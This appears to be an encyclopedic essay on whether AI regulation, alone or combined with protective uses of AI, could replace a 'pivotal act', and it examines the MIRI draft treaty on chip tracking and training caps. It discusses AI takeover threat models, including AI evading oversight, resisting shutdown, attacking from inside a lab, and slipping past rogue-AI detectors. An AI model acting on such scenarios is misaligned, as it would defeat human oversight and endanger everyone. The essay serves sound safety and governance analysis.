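# Whether AI regulation can replace a pivotal act, alone or combined with protective uses of AI

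## What would have to be prevented, and for how long

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. The worst outcome that researchers attribute to misalignment is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Much of the field works on aligning one particular system, usually the next and most capable one. Even if that succeeds, other companies and states can build powerful systems too, and much smaller groups may later be able to. One dangerous system among theirs might be enough to cause a takeover.

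One proposed answer is a pivotal act, a decisive action that permanently improves humanity's long-run prospects, for example by preventing all dangerous AI projects. People would usually take this action with the help of advanced AI. Another proposed answer is regulation, here meaning any rule or agreement that can limit an actor's access to advanced AI for some period. Some plans combine regulation with protective uses of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether regulation can replace a pivotal act, with or without these protective uses, depends on what the pivotal act was meant to achieve.

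### Why one safe system is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that weaker and weaker actors will become able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They will need a shrinking share of the world's computing power to do so, because the chips that train AI models (GPUs) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others could too. In his view, if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

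Building a deliberately weak AI does not help either. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but owning one does not stop a rival laboratory that catches up six months later. He concludes that the first builders of a powerful aligned AI must use it for a pivotal act while there are still few of them.

Yudkowsky's figures of two years and five actors are guesses, and he offers no data for them. His argument requires only that the ability spreads. It also doesn't depend on a strict standard of alignment, since he would accept a system that performed its pivotal task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. Even if engineers did far better than that, the difficulty would remain, because it concerns the systems that other people build.

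The case for a pivotal act, or for any substitute, depends on whether AI could take over at all, which nobody has settled. If it could, something has to prevent it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations for *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they write that loss of control may occur if systems come to evade oversight, execute long-term plans and resist shutdown, but that experts differ widely on how likely this is. Computer Weekly reports that they also judged, in February 2026, that the AI systems of the time could not yet bring such scenarios about, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how AI might. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares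 argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and gave his verdict in the review's title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### Three ways out, and a reply

In August 2023 Otto Barten, who works professionally on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), turned Yudkowsky's difficulty into an argument for regulation. Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, held that people are safe only if "no-one, ever" can build an unaligned powerful AI. He saw three ways to bring that about:

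- an aligned AI performs a pivotal act;
- lasting regulation limits access to advanced AI, for all actors and for as long as necessary;
- defense beats offense, so that aligned AIs protect humanity indefinitely from the unaligned ones that others build.

As far as Barten could tell, no laboratory was planning a pivotal act. Like governments and think tanks, the laboratories talked about non-proliferation and rules. He argued that even if one laboratory solved alignment, careless or malicious actors could still run a powerful system without safety measures, so rules would have to keep it out of their hands. Rules strong enough to deny such a system to almost everyone could also deny it to everyone, including the leading laboratories, which would amount to a pause. If the pause held, it would remove the danger of takeover even though nobody had solved alignment. Barten concluded that people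 who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation first, and that industry could handle alignment and bear the burden of proving its systems safe.

Barten understates how much harder it is to stop everyone than to stop almost everyone. The leading laboratories may support a rule that exempts them, but they probably will not support one that stops them. Barten also overstates his point when he says that aligning an AGI would not reduce existential risk, because a laboratory that aligns its own system at least removes the danger from that system.

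A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Barten whether an aligned AGI could help detect and prevent unaligned ones. Barten distinguished preventing unaligned AIs from coming into existence from stopping those that already exist. Stopping existing ones is the contest between offense and defense. Preventing new ones means overriding the people who want to build them, which only a state could do lawfully, so Barten counted it as AI-assisted regulation. He granted that this might lower the risk somewhat, but thought it far-fetched at the time and less urgent than getting any regulation in place.

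Another participant, commenting on the original post, rejected the premise. They argued that an AI aligned well enough to do research and run industry and security forces could build up such a large lead in resources that any later misaligned system would have no realistic chance against it. On this view, a ban would still be necessary after AGI only if alignment had failed. Barten doubted that people would let even an aligned AI grow that strong, because he expected most of them to want its power limited. The objection still matters because it makes the problem depend on how much stronger the first aligned systems are than later ones.

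Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, replied in the same thread that the choice between regulation and a pivotal act is a false dichotomy. Most approaches he had heard of combine regulation with many transformative AI technologies, each of which lowers the risk a little, until together they equal a pivotal act. In these approaches, regulation gives people time to use the technologies, which then strengthen the regulation or shift the balance from offense to defense, and eventually the world becomes secure. This assumes a fairly slow takeoff, in which the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI leaves time for many steps.

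Martin tied the proposal to the model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023), which treats catastrophe as the end of a chain of conditional probabilities. The combined strategy aims to lower two of those probabilities: the chance that misaligned systems, once deployed, can cause a large global catastrophe, and the chance that humans then fail to prevent a complete takeover. Both can fall while some misaligned systems still exist, so the strategy can reduce risk without perfect prevention.

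Barten had named three options rather than two, and he expected research to find more. He also described hybrids, in which states might enforce hardware rules with the help of aligned AI, or some kinds of regulation might improve the odds that defense succeeds. He and Martin mainly disagree about how long regulation must last. Barten thinks it must last as long as the danger does, possibly forever, while Martin thinks it must last until other measures have made the danger small. Martin's plan requires governments to sustain regulation for less time, but it depends on protective technologies being developed and working, and he conceded in 2023 that nobody had yet described it in much realistic detail. He later objected that the term "pivotal act" presupposes a single action, when people and AI systems would take many in a takeoff of months or longer.

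In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) examined whether aligned AI could defend against a hostile system strong enough to take over. They found the balance between offense and defense uncertain, and concluded that a world with many developers may remain in danger even after alignment is technically solved.

### Three tests for a substitute

A measure that replaces a pivotal act has to apply to everyone and last permanently to satisfy Barten's "no-one, ever", and it has to start in time to meet Yudkowsky's deadline. It can therefore fail by missing someone, ending too soon or starting too late.

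A measure has **reach** if it covers everyone who could build a dangerous system, a group that grows every year if Yudkowsky is right about chips and algorithms. A law can cover them by forbidding the work or by controlling what the work requires. A defense can do so by holding against a hostile system no matter who built it. Barten defines regulation so loosely that limiting one firm's access for one month could qualify. His conclusion needs global and indefinite limits, so a measure can meet his definition and still not replace a pivotal act.

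Regulation that reaches only some developers may even do harm. In a later discussion of governance strategies, Martin called a half-successful moratorium the worst of all worlds if alignment is feasible, because the developers who comply lose their lead and their chance to build defenses, and someone else builds the misaligned system anyway. In *Racing through a minefield*, one of the essays Martin's reply pointed to, Karnofsky (2022) similarly warns that pushing AI forward too fast could lead to catastrophe, but that going too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one.

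**Duration: does it last until the danger is over?** A little arithmetic makes this precise. Let r(t) be the yearly risk of takeover at time t, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through a short stretch of time dt is then 1 − r(t)dt. Multiply these chances over all the stretches from now until year T, and the result is

chance of survival = exp(−H), where H = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt.

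H is the yearly risk summed over time. At a constant risk of 1% a year, H reaches 1 after a century, and the chance of survival is exp(−1), or about 37%. After two centuries it is about 14%. A lower constant rate only delays the decline. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after a thousand years.

If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, its sum over all future time is finite, 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144. The chance of surviving forever is then exp(−0.144), or about 87%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one, and the result changes considerably with them. If the risk starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the chance of permanent survival is about 49%. If it starts at 1% and halves every thirty years, the chance is about 65%.

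A secure future requires the yearly risk to fall fast enough that the sum of all future yearly risks is small. A slower fall is not enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and falls to half of that after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on. The chance of survival is still about 79% after a century and 63% after a thousand years, but it eventually approaches zero because the sum H grows without limit.

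If a temporary ban holds the risk near zero for thirty years and the risk then returns to 1% a year, the chance of survival declines exactly as it would have without the ban, only thirty years later. Yudkowsky's complaint that restraint delays the deadline without lifting it is correct in this case. Martin's proposal concerns a different case, in which people use the thirty years to lower the risk they will face when the ban ends. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related conclusion about existential risk in general, that the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because protecting one century is worth less if the next is just as dangerous.

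**Timing.** Any measure has to work before AI able to take over arrives, and that date may not coincide with any milestone forecasters usually track. In notes from a workshop on his model, Martin distinguishes three milestones: transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world; AGI, which forecasters define by performance on tests; and "APS" systems, which combine advanced capabilities with planning and strategic awareness, and need human-like ability only at the tasks a takeover involves. Researchers disagree about the order in which these will come. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems probably precede transformative AI. If so, a government that waits for AI to transform the economy will act only after APS systems exist.

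Rules that apply only when a company releases a model could also take effect too late. In one scenario that Barten and Martin consider, an AI begins its attack inside the laboratory, during development or shortly after it. This AI is far better than people at hacking but only about as good at long-term planning. They also describe a slower scenario, in which a widely deployed system gathers power and resources before it attacks. They acknowledge that both scenarios come from extrapolation, analogy and thought experiment, because there are no historical cases.

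In the example with a starting risk of 1% and a halving time of ten years, half of all the risk that humanity will ever face falls in the first decade. If the risk instead stays at 1% for ten years before it begins to decline, the formula gives a 78% chance of permanent survival, down from 87%. With a starting risk of 5%, the same delay lowers the chance from 49% to 29%.

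## The pivotal act as one decisive use of AI

Yudkowsky and his colleagues deliberately kept the definition of a pivotal act narrow. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers alignment theory, reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, researchers were applying it to events that settle the outcome in humanity's favor or drastically raise the chance of a good outcome.

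The narrow definition keeps people from calling every useful thing pivotal. Suppose engineers confine an AI so that it can only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, and a computer checks each proof and then deletes it. Arbital rejects the argument that this AI is pivotal because it will advance mathematics, which helps alignment research. Arbital's reasons are that mathematics has many other inputs and that the world would be in as much danger as before. If indirect benefits counted, a researcher could justify spending an AI safety grant on a paper about unemployed truck drivers by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI.

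Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a large deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Dealing continues until it turns up a red ace (a good outcome), a black ace (a disaster) or a card that stops the game. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would change everything, for better or worse. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal even though the dealing continues. Arbital does not count a card as pivotal if it only slowed the dealing by 1%, or if it raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though the latter would be highly desirable.

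Regulation could resemble several of these cards. A rule that delays AI slightly only slows the dealing, while a ban that held forever would be the joker. Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that people had begun to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan will secure the future provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Martin's combined strategy has this form.

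The definition works badly when small changes add up. Forty cards that each raised the chance of a red ace by one percentage point would together take it from 50% to 90%, yet none would be pivotal. One commenter in the same discussion disagreed with the term because it assumes that many small changes generally do not add up.

### Burning the GPUs

The best-known example of a pivotal act comes from a September 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about alignment. Yudkowsky supposed that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few groups had AGI, and that one of them would have to act within that period. His example of a powerful enough act was building nanosystems, molecule-sized machines that copy themselves in the open air, and using them only to melt all the world's GPUs.

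The AI would first have to invent self-copying machines, a technology that nobody has. The machines would then have to spread through every country, recognize GPUs inside data centers and ordinary computers, destroy the GPUs without killing people nearby, and stop copying themselves when they had finished. The operators could not practice, because the rest of the world would notice the first attempt.

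Yudkowsky granted that this would take a great deal of alignment work and that some other task would be easier to align. He had one in mind but did not name it because it was just as politically unacceptable. He used the GPU example to indicate how much power a pivotal act needs, and he could truthfully tell anyone who was shocked that he did not plan to do it. In *AGI Ruin* he calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required.

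Melting every GPU once would halt the projects that depend on them, including those in countries that would never sign a treaty, but people could make more GPUs. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that governments would treat the responsible team as an enemy, rebuild the chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. Another agreed that the act would not be pivotal unless something also prevented new GPUs, and suggested nanomachines that survive and keep destroying them. The first commenter expected people to design chips that the nanomachines would not recognize. To stay ahead of those designs, the team would have to watch the world's hardware industry indefinitely and hold off any army that tried to interfere. The first commenter concluded that the team would have to become a world government, and that an AI could hardly help it do so safely unless people had already solved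 most of alignment.

### Uploading fifty researchers

Arbital also gives an example in which the operators leave rival projects alone and use AI to speed up the people trying to solve alignment. The AI follows instructions and can build molecular nanotechnology, but its builders have kept it from modeling human minds in great detail. The operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers, copying their minds into computers, and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

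At that speed, each researcher gets about 27 years in one calendar day and 2,500 years in three months, the short end of Yudkowsky's window. The researchers might still fail, but Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because the outcome no longer depends on the fifty racing everyone else at equal speed. They now have practically unlimited time to check their work.

The figure of 2,500 years overstates the plan's benefit, because only the uploaded researchers' thinking speeds up. If they train a model for a week to test an idea, the wait will feel to them like 190 years. The plan therefore helps most if researchers can solve alignment through theory, and much less if the work depends on experiments.

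The AI also needs more ability than the simple instruction suggests. It has to master neuroscience well enough to copy a mind faithfully, while its builders keep it from studying minds closely. Commenters on LessWrong doubted that an AI could do this and remain limited. One gave what they called the standard counterargument, that AI systems will pass human ability before anyone can run human minds on computers.

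### Why Yudkowsky thinks a weak AI cannot do it

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no AI too weak to be dangerous could perform a pivotal act. If ordinary ability were enough, people could perform one now. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI must therefore find plans that people could not find, and people can't reliably check a plan whose workings they don't understand. An AI whose actions people could fully predict would be weaker than they are in that domain.

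He also argues that engineers cannot give a system only the abilities that one task requires. A system that drives red cars well can also drive blue cars, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common, and an AI that can design machines to destroy GPUs could likewise design other weapons. Engineers can safely train a system only where its mistakes are harmless, but must then trust it where one mistake could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

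The first step of Yudkowsky's argument is the weakest. People may be unable to stop dangerous AI projects today because they lack workers, money, evidence or political agreement, and an AI could supply some of these without being superhuman. A million copies of a competent programmer could secure a lot of software without knowing anything human programmers don't. Yudkowsky dismisses such measures as too weak because, for example, better public debate would not stop a rival that is six months behind. He may be right about each measure alone, but he gives no argument that they would fail in combination. He also left room for an exception in 2021, when he told Ngo that he would be extremely interested in any pivotal act that required only an AI able to prove theorems, though neither of them knew of one.

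If weak systems cannot perform a pivotal act, the remaining hope is a powerful system with a narrow task. Yudkowsky considers it hopeless to build, on the first try, an AI whose goals exactly match what humanity would want and that people could safely leave to run the world. He thinks an AI that does not fully share human values but still lets people correct it is less hopeless, though it will probably fail too. Its builders should ask as little of it as possible, because each additional subject it has to reason about is another chance for it to find a dangerous plan. Arbital therefore treats the choice of task as the central question for limited AI. The task has to be pivotal, but also narrow enough that a system built to do little else could be much safer.

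Ngo suggested asking the AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous than asking for nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought a system trained mainly to predict and explain might understand the world better than people do without pursuing goals in it, and so could answer such questions fairly safely. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, whatever its designers call it. If Ngo is right, the first strong AI systems can help with safety long before anyone needs to trust one with nanotechnology.

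### The harm that the intention does

In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made a different objection to the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He was less concerned with whether a pivotal act would work than with what would happen during the years an organization spent preparing for one. He considered a laboratory that intends to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects by hacking their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the public with AI-made campaigns against them, or threatening them.

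Such a laboratory has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects them to work badly with other institutions and, as the staff grows and changes, to distrust each other. If they obtain a powerful system, they'll feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them or defend itself. People who leave will tell other companies about the plan, and those companies will fear for their property and even their physical safety. Critch predicts that these companies will race harder and take more risks.

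*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* describes the racing problem as a game between two equally capable developers. Its calculations were done by software and not carefully checked, but a simple case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, the status quo 0, building the first friendly AI 1, and seeing the rival build it 0. Suppose also that an attempt has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the winner of a race immediately controls all further AI development. Neither developer wants to start, because racing alone is worth −0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, worse than the status quo. But a developer who believes the other has started will join, because staying out is worth −0.6, while joining gives an even chance of winning and is worth −0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.4.

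Suppose instead that the winner cannot stop the loser, who then makes a separate attempt with its own 60% risk. Both attempts are safe only 16% of the time, so joining is worth −0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = −0.76, and staying out is better. A credible plan to shut down the loser thus makes joining a race attractive. If both developers were going to race anyway, the same plan would help by lowering the risk of catastrophe from 84% to 60%. These payoffs are invented, but they show why Critch and his opponents can each be right under different assumptions about whether a race has already begun.

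Critch also found a gap in the usual argument for pivotal acts. He accepted that one safe AGI does not remove the danger from other projects, but he did not think it followed that the first team should attack them. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch was even willing for humanity to develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he objected to AGI developers being the ones to do it.

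Several readers thought Critch had misdiagnosed his opponents. One wrote that people who favor a pivotal act are simply much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He noted that the world had not banned it, even though people understand plagues and no giant industry profits from the work. He estimated that a team aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than one aiming for joint action by governments, even after allowing for the reactions Critch described. Wentworth gave no calculation for this estimate, and Critch did not compare the two chances of success.

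Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, where having less of one means needing more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who ruled the world would need no special technology. Any realistic plan needs some of each. The pivotal act lies near the technical extreme and a global ban near the political one.

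### A pivotal process instead

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed an alternative that he called a pivotal process. He agreed that humanity has to change course on a large scale, but wanted many institutions to bring the change about in many steps. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies and states designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territories. Critch claimed that working piece by piece is safer than planning to change the whole world at once, because it alarms fewer people and does not require a laboratory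 full of developers who think like villains. He did not claim that the system would be sufficient, or that humanity would manage to coordinate on it.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and what would keep such a global dictatorship friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. His questions apply to any global control of AI, including a treaty that its members enforce. Sharing enforcement among many states reduces the fear that one laboratory will seize control, but it does not settle what happens to a state that refuses to join.

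Other readers argued about whether anyone could hack the immune system. A commenter who builds hardware and software professionally explained how to harden it with simple alarm messages, encryption and human review, but concluded that the more basic problem was recognizing a rogue AI at all, since a detector that misses one fails without any hacking. Another reader argued that a crude detector would either shut down nearly everything or let a careful AI pass. A more precise detector would have to be right from the start or receive constant updates, and each update would give an attacker a new way in.

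Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, welcomes the idea of pivotal processes but opposes any stigma on pivotal acts. In his comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he distinguishes a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. Similarly, adding steps and participants may make a careful AGI project less likely to do damage but let a less careful one overtake it. Bensinger expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI's arrival unless a pivotal act or process is completed before then. He also looks for less destructive acts, and likes one in which thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers monitor AGI projects around the world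 and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens.

One critic thought that the concept of a pivotal act misleads people. In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the critic argued that most AI safety will come from many ordinary measures, just as engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. Commandos who stormed the control room at Chernobyl in time would have prevented the accident, but nobody designs for that. Bensinger answered that general lessons about complex systems provide little information about an unprecedented invention, and that anyone who relies on them too heavily will die in the exceptional case. Each gave the other's preferred route roughly a 2% to 5% chance of being what saves humanity. They disagreed about whether AI ability will jump suddenly or grow steadily,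 and about how likely disaster is if nobody does anything drastic.

The blogger Scott Alexander took a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act might be a bad idea, but suggested that good people who find themselves able to carry one out perhaps should. They would then know that AGI had arrived, that rivals were probably close behind, and that existing regulation had failed, since it had not stopped their own project. He did not expect a norm of doing so to speed up the race, because people who care about the world should be equally glad if another well-meaning team acts first.

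Alexander recognized that a team might act without being sure that its own AI was aligned. He left this to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased. One reason is that if several teams estimate the danger with some error, the team that underestimates it most will tend to act first, even if the estimates are right on average.

### How much time a successful act would buy

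People usually want a pivotal act to gain time for solving alignment properly. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how that time might run out even after every rival had disappeared. In its scenario, people who have enhanced their own intelligence use a limited AI to upload themselves and end all outside competition permanently. A majority of them can vote to take away some members' right to vote, or to launch a "sovereign" AI, which would shape the world according to a goal they have chosen. They plan to study the goal for as long as necessary. Then the most recently enhanced members discover that the enhancement has changed their values. They will lose their influence if the others find out, so they press for an early launch.

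The scenario makes generous assumptions about the plan, including that the limited AI keeps everyone calm and sane and guarantees that the sovereign AI will pursue the goal they chose. The goal itself could still have a flaw nobody has noticed. For example, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want on reflection. In a well-known version of this proposal, a parliament of human interests bargains over the result. For years nobody noticed that this version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

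Every detail makes the scenario less probable, but a simpler case involves only ordinary politics. Suppose launching the sovereign AI requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and the side that now has two-thirds is slowly losing support. That side has a reason to launch while it still has the votes. The parties to an international ban could face the same temptation.

A reader objected that an act is not pivotal unless it buys ample time. Others replied that Arbital calls uploading fifty researchers pivotal, even though those researchers might also fail. If the definition requires ample time, nobody can know whether an act was pivotal until long after they have taken the risk.

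### Reach, duration and timing

A successful pivotal act that disables or controls other AI projects has better reach than any rule, because it does not depend on anyone's consent. Uploading fifty researchers lacks this advantage because it does not constrain other projects, and melting GPUs does not stop projects that can do without them.

The effect of a single pivotal act lasts only until people rebuild, so the team has to keep preventing them from rebuilding or use the pause to build something more durable. Continued prevention amounts to regulation by a government that nobody chose. Arbital describes a hoped-for case in which an AI would need to prevent hostile superintelligences only temporarily, but this works only if the researchers finish their work in time.

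The survival formula also shows how dangerous an act can be and still improve the odds of survival. Let f be the chance that the act causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and let H′ be the total risk remaining afterward. The chance of survival is then (1 − f) × exp(−H′), compared with exp(−H) if nobody acts. If the act removed all later risk, H′ would be zero, and the act would improve the odds whenever f was below 1 − exp(−H). If the yearly risk would halve every ten years without an act, that limit is about 13% for a starting risk of 1% a year and about 51% for a starting risk of 5%. If disaster is nearly certain within a few years, as Bensinger believes, even a very dangerous act is worth trying. An act that only postpones the danger leaves H′ equal to H, so in the long run it doesn't justify any added risk.

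Timing is the hardest requirement for a pivotal act. The act can begin only when an AI strong enough to perform it exists, so it does nothing about the risk from earlier systems or the risk that the AI meant to perform it takes over first. Yudkowsky estimates that the operators would then have between three months and two years to make that AI reliable enough, and they could not test it on the real task.

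## How a ban on dangerous AI would work and how long it could hold

Governments could enforce a ban on dangerous AI with the inspectors, export controls and sanctions they already have. A ban could therefore start before anyone has built the powerful and trustworthy AI that a pivotal act requires. But governments would have to find everyone who might build a dangerous system and stop them for as long as the danger lasts.

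### Whether rules are necessary, and whether they are enough

In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Barten argues for a ban on the grounds that rules remain necessary even after somebody has solved alignment, unless a pivotal act or a lasting advantage for defense takes their place. Barten also argues that permanent rules that bind everyone would be enough without alignment.

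The case that rules are necessary depends on Barten's judgment, which he presented as a personal bet, that offense will beat defense and no pivotal act will happen. He thought governments were more likely to agree on good enough controls over hardware or data than a laboratory was to solve alignment in time and then carry out a successful pivotal act, especially if public awareness of the danger kept growing. He gave no probabilities, which he acknowledged are hard to estimate.

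The claim that lasting rules would remove the danger is true only because it assumes that the rules work. Governments may need a rule and still be unable to enforce it on everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point to the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. An AI ban with four such exceptions would fail Barten's own test of "no-one, ever".

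Barten also told a critic that the rules needed with an aligned AGI and those needed without one are almost exactly the same. The wording of the laws might be the same, but enforcement would differ, because a government can use aligned AI to enforce them only after somebody has solved alignment. Until then, it has to rely on people and on AI it cannot fully trust. One advantage of a total ban over a partial one is that no exempt laboratories would go on making discoveries that others could steal.

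Barten would let a company build AGI if it could prove the system safe, so his ban is a licensing rule under which nobody yet qualifies. The rule needs people to judge the proof and to catch anyone who builds without a license. A commenter on his post said that nobody yet knew which regulation would be sufficient. Several groups have since written detailed proposals.

### Finding and counting the chips

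Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In late 2025, they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they thought governments were not yet willing to do so. They describe their numbers as guesses.

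The draft begins with chips because training an advanced AI takes thousands of specialized ones, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors inside these chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips also need. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to the data center that installs it. China is developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would have to watch too.

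Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility open to inspection. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. To find unregistered clusters, governments would study sales records and power consumption, interview technicians and protect informants.

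The draft sets its limit at 16 H100s because a cluster of that size is too slow to train a forbidden model in a practical amount of time. But Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors can reliably find clusters that small. They expect inspectors to find a data center with 100,000 H100s easily, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

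### Caps on training

The draft sorts training runs by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The times below assume chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
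| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

The cap is deliberately lower than the training compute leading developers already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. People could keep running these models, because anyone can download many of them and no treaty could recall the copies. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

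A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The coalition's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

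Inspectors also have to know what registered chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does, so a data center with slow cables between its chips can run finished models for users but cannot train a large new one. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, install cameras, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

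It is harder to check that a finished model is not doing something dangerous, such as research toward a better AI. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to contribute much to such research, so the draft concentrates on training. That judgment becomes less likely to hold with each stronger model developers train before a ban begins.

A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council approves the request, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Council decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft leaves both countries free to use their own intelligence services, which would probably matter more than the formal inspections whenever the two suspected each other.

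### Limits on research, and penalties

If people keep finding better methods, they can build stronger models without using more compute. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many small sites, since both would make a project easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

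Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of key AI researchers. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only some hundreds of these are critical to building the most advanced models. Officials would interview former AI researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose projects are hard to tell from forbidden research. They could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists to keep them from selling their knowledge.

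The task is harder than these numbers suggest. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the draft estimates that at least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching 5,000 known experts might stop the next large model from a famous laboratory, but a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose relying mostly on informants and intelligence work to address it.

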